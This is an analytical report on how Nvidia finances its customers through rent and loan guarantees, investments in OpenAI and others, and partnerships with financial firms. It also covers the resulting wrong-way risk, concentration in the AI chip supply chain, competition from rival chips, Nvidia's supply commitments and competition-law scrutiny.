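Nishball and colleagues illustrate the terms with a neocloud that rents out GB300s, a recent Nvidia model, at $6.75 an hour in the first year. Nvidia guarantees $3.68 an hour. The neocloud keeps all of its rent up to that level and gives Nvidia 40% of the remaining $3.07, or $1.23, which leaves the neocloud with $5.52. Over six years, Nvidia would collect about 18% of the neocloud's revenue.

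Nvidia is effectively selling insurance against low rents, and its share of high rents is the premium. If the market rent fell to $3.00 while the guaranteed price was still $3.68, Nvidia would lose 68 cents an hour on each chip, even if it used the computing itself. For 10,000 chips running all year, the loss would be about $60 million.

Rents would have to fall a long way for this to happen often. The guaranteed price declines over time and averages $2.36 in the illustration, while the market price for a six-year contract was about $4. Nishball and colleagues chose a low guaranteed price for the illustration, though, and expect most neoclouds to negotiate a higher one.

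A bank decides how much to lend by assuming the worst case, in which Nvidia is the only tenant. Even then, the project's cash must cover interest and repayments at least 1.3 times, which usually allows a loan of 70–80% of the cost. In the same model, the neocloud's owners earn 25.4% a year with Nvidia's promise and 40.7% without it, but few neoclouds could borrow enough without it to earn the higher return. If they have to call on the promise, they earn about zero. SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to lenders in this market, so it has a commercial interest in the market's growth.

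### From $100 billion for OpenAI to a guarantee in Ohio

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability* describes the stake as non-voting shares and notes that the money would return to Nvidia as hardware purchases.

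OpenAI would still have needed far more money from elsewhere. A month earlier, Huang had estimated that Nvidia receives about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, so an investment of $10 billion per gigawatt would have covered less than a third of OpenAI's purchases from Nvidia.

The two companies never turned the letter into a contract on those terms. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. The following month Huang said that a $100 billion investment would probably no longer happen, because OpenAI was expected to go public. Nvidia had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. According to Duprey, Nvidia's commitments to frontier labs came to nearly $50 billion.

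In August 2026 Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The developer SB Energy is building the campus, where OpenAI will lease data centres with 4.25 gigawatts of computing for 20 years. SB Energy needs reliable rent to finance construction, and OpenAI does not yet have the credit rating to reassure lenders without Nvidia's guarantee. The companies had reportedly discussed a guarantee of as much as $250 billion.

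The full $105 billion is not yet at risk. The campus has nine phases, and the guarantee for each generally begins with its lease, in 2028 at the earliest, then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Colette Kress explained in November that the support applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

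The guarantees also end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. If it stays too weak financially to earn one, Nvidia would remain bound by the guarantees for up to 20 years.

At $35 billion a gigawatt, filling the campus would bring Nvidia about $150 billion in sales and, at its current margin, about $110 billion in gross profit. That profit is slightly more than the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantees, and OpenAI would probably need to replace the chips several times in 20 years. But the guarantees cover rent and power, not chips, so someone still has to finance the $150 billion.

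Nvidia holds shares in both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI, according to Parekh. It also guarantees OpenAI's payments to SB Energy and will supply the equipment in the building.

### Six financial firms and $500 billion

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. Roytburg (2026), in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*, explains that a separate financing company would borrow from investors to buy Nvidia's chips. An AI company would lease the chips, and its payments would repay the investors.

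Much of the money would come from insurers and pension funds, which want steady, long-term income because they have to pay customers decades from now. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* predicts that the financial firms will bundle many leases and sell investors a share of the income. This spreads the risk of any one failure but helps much less if all the leases lose value together.

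Nvidia may support the resale value of the chips for up to 25% of some projects. Duprey puts Nvidia's largest possible share at $125 billion, assuming the partners raise the full $500 billion and Nvidia supports every deal to the limit.

In August, Nvidia had signed only nonbinding memoranda of understanding, and it warned investors that these might not lead to final agreements. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the partners had closed no loans by mid-November. The $500 billion is therefore a target and is separate from the sums Nvidia has committed.

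### Why one guarantee pays and a hundred may not

Suppose Nvidia sells a cloud company $1 billion of chips at a gross margin of 75%, close to its actual margin. The chips cost $250 million to make, so Nvidia earns a gross profit of $750 million. The customer pays $300 million and borrows the other $700 million with Nvidia's guarantee. The customer has a 20% chance of defaulting. If it does, the lender loses 60% of the loan and Nvidia has to cover that loss.

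A default would cost Nvidia 0.60 × $700 million = $420 million. The chance of default is one in five, so the expected cost is 0.20 × $420 million = $84 million, far less than the $750 million profit.

If the customer fails, Nvidia still comes out $330 million ahead ($750 million − $420 million). If Nvidia had also supplied the customer's own $300 million by buying shares, and lost all of it, it would still have $30 million left before research and other expenses. A supplier with a 10% margin would earn $100 million on the sale and lose $420 million on the default, so it could not afford to offer the same terms.

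The calculation assumes that the customer would not have bought the chips without the guarantee. If Nvidia could have sold the same chips to Microsoft with no guarantee, it has taken on an expected cost of $84 million for no extra sales. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that it still had some supply constraints, so some of its support that year may have changed who bought the chips more than how many it sold. The Ohio guarantees are different because they concern chips Nvidia will deliver from 2028, when supply may be plentiful.

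Suppose Nvidia makes a hundred such sales. It earns $75 billion in gross profit and guarantees $70 billion of loans. On average, 20 customers default, costing Nvidia $8.4 billion in total. If customers defaulted for unrelated reasons, such as bad management at one and a construction delay at another, the number of defaults would rarely fall outside 12 to 28, and Nvidia would rarely pay more than about $12 billion.

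But the customers own the same kind of chip and depend on the same rents. Suppose the market for computing holds up four times out of five, and only five customers default when it does. One time in five it slumps, and 80 default. The average number of defaults is still 20, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20, and the average cost is still $8.4 billion. In a slump, however, Nvidia pays 80 × $420 million = $33.6 billion.

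Nvidia would probably owe more than this, because 80 lenders would be trying to sell used chips at the same time. If they lost 85% of each loan instead of 60%, Nvidia would owe $47.6 billion. The used chips would also compete with its new ones. If that cut its gross profit for the following year from $75 billion to $37.5 billion, Nvidia would owe more than its gross profit for that year.

Bankers call this wrong-way risk, because the guarantor has to pay most when it is least able to. Nvidia's shares in its customers would lose value in the same slump. Some of the profit from the original sales would also be unavailable to cover the losses, since Nvidia spent $39 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone.

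Investors already treat the neoclouds as exposed to the same dangers. Parekh reports that the shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN all fell by 15–20% in one week in October 2026, and that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, a sign that lenders feared a default. None of the three companies had defaulted.

Nvidia's position is riskier than the example in one respect. OpenAI accounts for up to 89% of Nvidia's guarantee ceiling, so the result depends mostly on one tenant.

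In November, Nvidia reported net income of $125 billion for the two quarters to October 2026. That exceeds the whole $118 billion ceiling, and any payments in Ohio would start years from now. At its current profits, Nvidia could easily honour its guarantees, but it is unclear how much of those profits would survive a slump bad enough to trigger the guarantees.

### Is the demand real?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because a supplier funds customers who spend much of the money on its products. Their main worry is that Nvidia's sales then become poor evidence of demand for computing. A Tom's Hardware article on GPUs as capital, from autumn 2025, gave two examples. Elon Musk's xAI was reportedly raising $20 billion, including $2 billion from Nvidia, largely to lease Nvidia chips from a separate company set up to buy them. Lambda, a neocloud, agreed to rent its servers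 back to Nvidia for $1.5 billion, which made Nvidia its largest customer.

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead investors. Nvidia buys $300 million of shares in a start-up, which spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports $300 million of revenue and $225 million of gross profit, and owns shares it values at $300 million. If the start-up then fails, Nvidia has in effect given away chips that cost it $75 million. Nvidia can easily bear that loss, but investors lose more if they bought Nvidia's shares because they mistook the $300 million for ordinary demand.

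Nvidia's filing shows that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of the fiscal year. That equals 24% of its revenue for those six months, up from about 1% a year earlier. The percentage is only a rough measure of how much of its revenue Nvidia funds itself, because it includes money invested in companies that buy few chips and leaves out money that customers borrow from others with Nvidia's support. Duprey reports that Nvidia's management expects roughly a quarter of its business next year to come from labs it supports with its balance sheet.

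Both figures suggest that circular demand is a large minority of Nvidia's sales. Hyperscalers accounted for 52% of its revenue in the same six months, and they mostly pay from their own cash and borrowing. But some of the chips they buy serve OpenAI and Anthropic, so their purchases depend partly on those labs' funding.

Joseph Moore, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by Roytburg, thinks the August partnerships ease the concern because outsiders would supply most of the capital. Outside investors provide a useful check if they study the demand for computing before they commit. Nishball and colleagues report that the best lenders now examine a neocloud's customers and prices as well as the guarantor's credit rating, but many still know little about demand and rely on the rating. Lenders who rely on Nvidia's rating are checking Nvidia's ability to pay rather than the demand for computing.

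There is better evidence that the chips are being used. Nishball and colleagues found that some neoclouds demanded up to the full value of a one-year contract in advance, and that customers accepted. Renters would not accept such terms if chips stood idle. The rise in H100 rents also indicates that demand in 2026 exceeded what Nvidia's own money could explain. However, some of these renters were spending venture capital, and strong demand in one year is little evidence of demand in the last years of a 20-year lease.

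Nvidia had paid nothing on its guarantees by October 2026, but this is weaker evidence because most of them had not yet taken effect. Kress also told analysts, "We're not making loans." That is a fair description of the guarantees, since a guarantor doesn't have to hand over money at the start, but it can lose as much as a lender if the borrower defaults.

In *Nvidia’s Risky Business*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls Nvidia's offer to support the value of used chips "in a certain sense, a price cut", since it puts Nvidia's profits at risk to make borrowing cheaper for its customers. He thinks competition from Google's and Amazon's chips forced Nvidia to make the offer, because buyers who are short of capital care a great deal about the initial price.

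In the example of the $1 billion sale, the guarantee had an expected cost of $84 million, so it was worth about as much as an 8.4% discount. If Nvidia had given the discount instead, it would have reported revenue of $916 million rather than $1 billion, and a gross margin of 72.7% rather than 75%. Nvidia records changes in the value of its guarantees for neoclouds under "other income", so they don't affect the gross margin that investors watch.

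Thompson's view fits the evidence better than the claim that Nvidia is inventing its own demand. A guarantee is also a discount that Nvidia can give to a neocloud without giving it to Microsoft. Unlike an ordinary discount, whose cost is known on the day of the sale, a guarantee costs Nvidia almost nothing in good times and a great deal in a slump.

### Lucent in 2000 and the Northern Pacific in 1873

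Critics often compare Nvidia with the companies that supplied telecom equipment around 2000. Lucent, the largest American one, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans. Its borrowers included WinStar, a young company that sold wireless internet connections to offices and could borrow up to $2 billion from Lucent. Investors lost confidence in such companies, and WinStar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Other customers failed at about the same time, and Lucent's revenue fell by more than two-thirds in three years. Lucent lost money on old loans just as new sales collapsed, an example of wrong-way risk.

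Nvidia is much stronger than Lucent was. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in six months, and its margins are far higher. Telecom companies also laid a lot of fibre that carried no traffic for years, while customers in 2026 were queuing for chips. The comparison is more convincing for the customers, because several AI labs and neoclouds need new money from investors to survive, as WinStar did.

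Thompson prefers a comparison with the banker Jay Cooke, who in 1870 agreed to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, a planned line from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast. Cooke was to receive a 12% commission, plus $200 of railway shares for every $1,000 of bonds he sold. Other financiers stayed away, so he used 1,500 salespeople and paid 1,300 newspapers to sell the bonds to ordinary savers. Between bond sales, he lent the railway his bank's deposits. In September 1873 he ran out of buyers and his bank failed, which set off a financial panic and a long depression. The railway later finished its line, after more than one bankruptcy.

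Thompson argues that new ways of raising money brought in people who wanted safety and did not understand the risk. He sees the same danger in the August partnerships, which would draw on insurance and pension savings. But Cooke's bank collapsed partly because depositors could demand their money at once, and Nvidia takes no deposits. Pension funds generally can't face such a run, so their losses would probably emerge more slowly.

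Supplier finance can work well for decades. Axios mentions the example of GMAC, the company through which General Motors lent money to car buyers. But GMAC lent to millions of drivers, who were much less likely to miss payments for the same reason than a few dozen companies renting out the same chips.

### What the terms let Nvidia ask for

In return for the Ohio guarantees, Nvidia got the right to be almost the only supplier of AI equipment on the campus. It also has an option to support about 3.8 more gigawatts there. OpenAI can still use other chips elsewhere, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. But a rival would find it very hard to win business at the Ohio site, even with a better or cheaper chip.

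The published terms for neoclouds are looser, letting them rent their chips to anyone and stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer will pay more. Nvidia influences them mainly through the cost of borrowing. CoreWeave paid about 10% interest on ordinary five-year bonds but 5.9% on a loan that Meta backed, according to Nishball and colleagues. On a $700 million loan, the difference is nearly $29 million a year. Nishball and colleagues estimate that raising a neocloud's interest rate from 5.6% to 10% would cut its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

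Lenders will probably charge a neocloud somewhat more with Nvidia's backing than with a hyperscaler's, but Nvidia's support could still determine whether the neocloud makes a decent profit. A neocloud that hopes for more support has a good reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips, even if no contract requires it to. There is no public evidence that Nvidia has threatened to withdraw support from a customer that bought from a rival, but customers may be cautious without any threat, as with the queue for chips in 2023.

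Nvidia can also choose whom to help. Axios reports that the six financial firms will submit "allocation requests" to Nvidia for projects they want it to support. When Nvidia signs a lease in its own name, it can decide which customer gets the building. A small cloud company may therefore need Nvidia's approval for its chips, its loan and its data centre, which gives Nvidia more power than it had when it only rationed chips.

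Large customers have much less to fear. Nvidia expects the biggest cloud companies to arrange their own land and power, and they can borrow cheaply without its help. OpenAI does need Nvidia's credit, but it has leverage because Nvidia would lose a great deal by letting it fail. Nvidia has committed $30 billion to OpenAI's shares and up to $105 billion to OpenAI's rent and power payments.

Nvidia can't easily withdraw the guarantees it has signed, but it can refuse to sign new ones. In November 2026 Kress said there was still "a lot of work to understand if those are the right types of investments", and International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that she promised to stay selective. A neocloud that had planned its next data centre around a guarantee from Nvidia could no longer be sure of getting one.

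## 2025 and 2026: rival chips and scarce components limit Nvidia's control

Nvidia's chips provided about two-thirds of the AI computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025. A cloud company or lab that can't get what it wants from Nvidia may find chips elsewhere, though often not enough of them. Nvidia also depends on a few companies for wafers, packaging and memory, and by October 2026 it had promised to pay its suppliers $390 billion.

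### How large Nvidia's share is

Nvidia sold only about 38% of AI chips by number in the third quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, but this count is misleading because chips differ greatly in speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100 equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure. On this measure, Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) v7, the latest version on sale in 2025, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

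By this measure, Nvidia supplied 61% of the computing power that the five largest designers sold in that quarter, but it received 77% of buyers' spending on the chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* has newer computing power figures, from the fourth quarter.

| Designer | Computing power, Q3 2025 | Spending, Q3 2025 | Computing power, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61.0% | 77.2% | 65.5% |
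| Google | 20.5% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| Amazon | 10.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| AMD | 5.2% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Huawei | 3.4% | 7.3% | 2.9% |

The fall in Amazon's share may reflect a revised estimate rather than lower sales. In January, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had shipped as many chips in the fourth quarter as in the third, and it is least confident in its figures for Amazon.

Nvidia's share of spending is higher than its share of computing power because its chips cost more for the same speed. On the third-quarter figures, buyers paid Nvidia about $16,600 for each H100 equivalent, while Google paid about $4,500 for the same computing power from its own TPUs. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture and pays Broadcom, an American chip company, to turn it into a finished design and arrange production at TSMC. Epoch AI counts only what Google pays Broadcom, which leaves out the cost of Google's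 own engineers and any markup Google might have charged an outside buyer. At Nvidia's prices, Google's computing power for the quarter would have cost $13.2 billion instead of $3.6 billion.

Huawei's chips, by contrast, cost about $28,400 per H100 equivalent, much more than Nvidia's. Chinese companies buy them mainly because they can't freely buy anything better.

The share of computing power is a better guide than the share of spending to how much of the world's AI could run without Nvidia, but spending better shows who earns the money. Neither measures how well the chips work in practice. An H100 equivalent comes from a specification sheet and ignores memory, networking and software, which all matter to a customer choosing a chip.

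Academic researchers appear to depend on Nvidia more than the industry as a whole does. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in AI research papers and projects that Nvidia's will make up about 91% of them in 2026. Large labs publish less about their hardware, so the count is weak evidence of which chips they use, but it fits the pattern that small users find it hardest to leave CUDA.

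### The concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 10 × 10² = 1,000. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

For the fourth quarter of 2025, the shares of computing power give

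65.5² + 21.6² + 4.9² + 5.0² + 2.9² ≈ 4,800,

and Nvidia's share alone contributes 4,290 of that. The third-quarter figures give about 4,300 for computing power and 6,100 for spending. Nvidia's own share would have to fall below about 42% before the index could drop under 1,800, whatever happened to everyone else.

The result also depends on which chips count as part of the market. In 2025 a start-up could rent time on a TPU or on Trainium, Amazon's accelerator, but it could not buy either chip for its own data centre. Counting only chips that outsiders could buy excludes Google and Amazon, which raises Nvidia's share to 89% and the index to about 8,000. Companies that rented their computing had much more choice than those that wanted to own it.

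### Concentration rises towards the raw materials

Akimitsu used the same index in the summer of 2026 to compare every stage of AI production. It had been difficult to say which stage was the most concentrated, because people who study the chip industry, cloud computing and mining usually measure concentration in different ways. The figures in the table below are his, except for the accelerator figure, which comes from the calculation above. The last column divides 10,000 by the index to give the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

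| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI accelerators | 4,800 | 2.1 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

He gives no concentration index for accelerators but reports analysts' estimates that one company supplies about 86% of them. That share alone would add 86² = 7,396 to the index, so accelerators could be almost as concentrated as packaging.

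Akimitsu's main finding is that markets are more concentrated closer to the raw inputs. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, and ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which gives the gallium market a concentration index of 9,804. Akimitsu argues that public debate has focused on AI models, where no company has a fifth of the usage he measured.

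Some of these figures are weaker than others. The model figure comes from a single service, OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to different models, and the cloud figure covers cloud services in general rather than AI computing. The mineral figures treat a whole country as one company. Frontier models also look highly concentrated when Akimitsu counts them by the developer's country, with an index of about 5,539, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. But the stages in the table all compare companies, and concentration still rises from cloud services to packaging and chip printing.

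A high index doesn't mean a company can charge a high price. TSMC dominates packaging more completely than Nvidia dominates accelerators, yet packaging a B200 costs about $1,100, or roughly 3% of a selling price near $32,000. If TSMC doubled the packaging price and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, customers would pay about 3% more. TSMC's control of packaging mostly gives it power over the availability of chips, since Nvidia would have almost nothing to sell if TSMC stopped packaging them.

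Market shares also leave out who owns, funds or supplies whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to record those links in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). They began with 36 developers of large AI models, searched Google month by month from November 2022, and had a language model extract relationships such as supply deals, investments and partnerships from the results. By October 2026, their data covered more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations.

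Cen and colleagues treat the industry as a network in which links usually run from supplier to customer. In their data, some chains of links lead back to where they started, and nobody in these cycles is clearly upstream. They say a cycle can be a healthy feedback loop or a sign of circular financing. Nvidia's relationship with OpenAI is one such cycle.

The dataset is useful for finding connections but a poor measure of how much they matter. A press release about a partnership can create a link just as a multibillion-dollar supply contract can, and private deals do not appear in the data. Nvidia was also one of the 36 starting points, so it would look well connected partly because the researchers searched for it.

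### Google's TPU becomes a product

Google's TPU is the strongest alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres, where it used them itself and rented some to cloud customers. In 2025 it began arranging to sell complete systems to outsiders. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, which Google and Anthropic confirmed that October, and named Meta as another large customer.

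Anthropic has since gone much further and will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's total data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so this deal is about two and a half times as large.

Production is growing quickly too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and double the computing power of the quarter before. But Google does not appear to have gained market share, because the whole market is growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued, quarterly sales doubled in the nine months to the third quarter of 2026,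 reaching the equivalent of about 9 million H100s. On this rough calculation, Broadcom's TPUs made up 22% of that total, almost the same as Google's share at the end of 2025.

Broadcom also helps other companies design their own chips. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says volumes of custom chips for both OpenAI and Meta are rising. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than three times what it was a year earlier. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, but Broadcom's is growing faster.

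Nvidia's competitors have started to finance their customers too. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has joined with Apollo and Blackstone, two of Nvidia's financing partners, to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion closed in June 2026. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the newest TPU matches or surpasses Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Because Tan sells the TPU, buyers' large orders are better evidence than his comparison.

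Rival chips give customers a second source but do not create an open market. Google, OpenAI and Meta all rely on Broadcom for their own chip designs, so a company that leaves Nvidia can easily become dependent on another powerful supplier.

### Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Amazon built Trainium mainly to make computing cheaper in its own cloud. Epoch AI prices a Trainium2 chip at about $4,000, less than a tenth of the price of a B300, Nvidia's later Blackwell chip. A customer needs nearly four Trainium2s to match the rated speed of one B300. They would still cost less than half as much, but they need more space, networking and electricity. The extra electricity matters a good deal to a company that can afford more chips than it can power. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a megawatt of Trainium2 provides 23% less computing than a megawatt of the other chips Anthropic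 uses.

AMD, like Nvidia, sells to anyone. Epoch AI's figures show that AMD's MI355X costs $27,500, compared with $43,000 for Nvidia's B300, which has about the same rated speed. Some of the difference is probably for server parts that Nvidia includes in its systems. AMD still had only about 5% of the computing power sold in late 2025. A chip price about a third lower was not enough to persuade most customers to change their software and networking, although the MI355X had only just reached the market.

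Huawei matters mostly inside China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. With a lot of help from the Chinese and American governments, Huawei limits Nvidia's control over Chinese buyers, but so far it gives a cloud company in Europe or India little to bargain with.

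### Which labs could train without Nvidia

Google DeepMind trains and runs its models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google has more TPUs than anyone else, and Epoch AI found that they were the main reason it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025.

Anthropic could probably also keep training without Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 accounted for about half of Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025, with TPUs and Nvidia's chips making up the rest. One Amazon campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Amazon reportedly built it for Anthropic. But in 2026 Anthropic began renting capacity from CoreWeave and SpaceX, whose data centres use Nvidia's chips, so losing access to those chips would slow it down even if it could keep training.

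OpenAI could not have done without Nvidia in 2025, and would still find it very hard in late 2026. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's computing capacity as predominantly Nvidia and estimates it at 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 1.25 to 2.19 million). Broadcom's TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 exceeded that central estimate, so the industry could in principle build OpenAI a replacement. But Google, Anthropic and Meta want those TPUs, and OpenAI's first self-designed chip only began shipping in 2026. OpenAI also has AMD chips on order. These alternatives make it less dependent on Nvidia for the computing it will add in 2028 than for what it runs now.

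Meta is in between, with many Nvidia chips, a TPU order and a growing supply of its own chips. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, built its Tennessee data centres around Nvidia's products and would find it very hard to replace them.

SemiAnalysis argues that a buyer benefits from TPUs "even before turning one on", because having a credible alternative to Nvidia helps it get better terms if it stays. A small start-up lacks this bargaining power because it can't credibly threaten to leave.

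### Everyone queues at the same factories

A customer that replaces Nvidia's chips with Google's, Amazon's or AMD's still depends on TSMC. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that the Taiwanese company makes almost all of these chips. An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's production would cut off supply to Nvidia and its main rivals at the same time.

The rivals also compete for the same components. Epoch AI found that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production.

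This difference determines how easily the industry can expand. An AI chip designer that needs more logic wafers can outbid phone and laptop makers, which use most of the capacity. Packaging and memory have hardly any buyers outside AI to outbid, so until suppliers build new lines, an extra unit for Nvidia usually means one fewer for Google, Amazon or AMD.

Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2025, with a range of 54–73%, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by Digital Today. The largest of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory has about 57% of the market. All three have real leverage over Nvidia on price, while TSMC's packaging business has very little.

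High memory prices may hurt Nvidia's rivals more than Nvidia. If the $2,900 of memory in a B200 doubled in price, the chip's production cost would rise from $6,400 to $9,300, and at a selling price of $32,000 Nvidia's margin would fall from 80% to 71%. A rival that sold a chip with the same costs for $9,000 would go from a $2,600 profit to a $300 loss. It would have to raise its price, reducing its price advantage over Nvidia. Still, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

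### $390 billion of orders

Nvidia has responded to these shortages by ordering far ahead. Its supply commitments, which are binding orders for future wafers, memory and other parts, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The comparable total in 2023 was about $15 billion. Shilov puts all of Nvidia's commitments at $540 billion, so the remaining $150 billion or so is for customers.

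Nvidia spent about $29 billion making the products it sold in the October quarter. At that rate, $390 billion of orders would cover more than three years of production. But in August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue growth of 70% for fiscal 2028, SiliconANGLE reports, and if its production costs grew as fast, the orders would last about two years.

Orders this large keep capacity away from rivals, whether or not Nvidia intends them to. A memory maker that has sold most of next year's output to Nvidia can't promise that memory to AMD. AMD then can't promise chips to a cloud company, so the cloud company has to order from Nvidia to be sure of filling its data center. A new chip company is in a worse position, because suppliers have little reason to reserve scarce capacity for a firm with no sales.

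But the doubling of TPU shipments in a single quarter shows that Nvidia hasn't shut out its largest rival. Google can also pay for capacity years in advance, and TSMC and the memory makers have good reason to keep several strong customers, because Nvidia could push their prices down if it became their only large buyer. Nvidia's long-term orders also make it safer for suppliers to build factories, and some of that new capacity will eventually serve other designers. The orders probably protect Nvidia more from small competitors than from Google or Amazon.

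They also bind Nvidia. If its sales halved from the October level, $390 billion of parts would last more than six and a half years at the current cost per product. By then, Nvidia would have replaced the chips that used those parts several times over. It could ask suppliers to postpone deliveries, and they might agree to keep their best customer. If it still had to write off a fifth of the total, the loss would be $78 billion, about as much as its operating income in the October quarter. The network-equipment maker Cisco had a smaller version of this problem in 2001, when it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory after the telecom boom ended.

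A slump would therefore hurt Nvidia through both unused parts and its commitments to customers. Its supply orders are about two and a half times as large as those commitments, and they help explain why Nvidia guarantees its customers' debts. Once Nvidia has promised to pay for the parts, it loses money on every chip it can't sell, so it has a strong reason to help customers borrow.

### A few very large customers

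Hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to July 2026, and its other data-centre customers bought $40.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Sales to those other customers had risen 138% in a year. Nvidia has worked hard to develop these smaller customers, but the hyperscalers' share rose from 55% to 56% in the following quarter.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These shares include chips the companies designed themselves. Nvidia's biggest customers are therefore already its most serious competitors, or soon will be.

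Some customers also have more influence than the sales figures show, because they rent computing power from Nvidia's direct buyers. Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

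Large buyers don't seem to have forced Nvidia's prices down much. Epoch AI cites estimates of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, depending on whether the buyer is a hyperscaler or a neocloud. If the hyperscalers pay the lower price, their size gets them a discount of about 9%. Nvidia's reported gross margin also rose to 74.8% in the October quarter, from 73.4% a year earlier, even though several of its largest customers had more chips of their own by then.

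The shortage explains most of this. If five companies shared the hyperscalers' $60.1 billion of purchases in that quarter equally, each would have spent about $12 billion. If one had moved a third of its orders to its own chips, Nvidia would have lost about $4 billion in sales, but in a shortage it could have sold the same products to someone else. In a slump, no other buyers would be waiting, and Nvidia would have hundreds of billions of dollars of parts on order. Many neoclouds would be unable to borrow, and the hyperscalers would be among the few customers with cash to spend. They could demand much lower prices, and those with good chips of their own could delay buying for longer than Nvidia could comfortably wait.

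## 2020 to 2026: competition authorities examine Nvidia

Competition authorities in the United States, Europe and China have examined Nvidia since 2020, some over planned acquisitions and others over how it sells chips. Their opposition ended Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. Only China's regulator has publicly concluded that Nvidia broke competition law, and it called that finding preliminary.

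### Market power is legal and abuse is not

A company has market power when it can keep prices well above its costs without losing many customers. Market power is legal in the United States and the European Union, since a company can gain it by making a better product.

Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on monopolies, the government has to prove that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept this power by something other than a better product, good management or luck. Article 102 of the EU treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position. EU courts normally presume that a company is dominant if it holds more than half of a market, and a dominant company is barred from some conduct that is legal for its smaller rivals. American law allows a monopolist to charge whatever customers will pay, while EU law can treat an extremely high price as an abuse, though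 such cases are rare.

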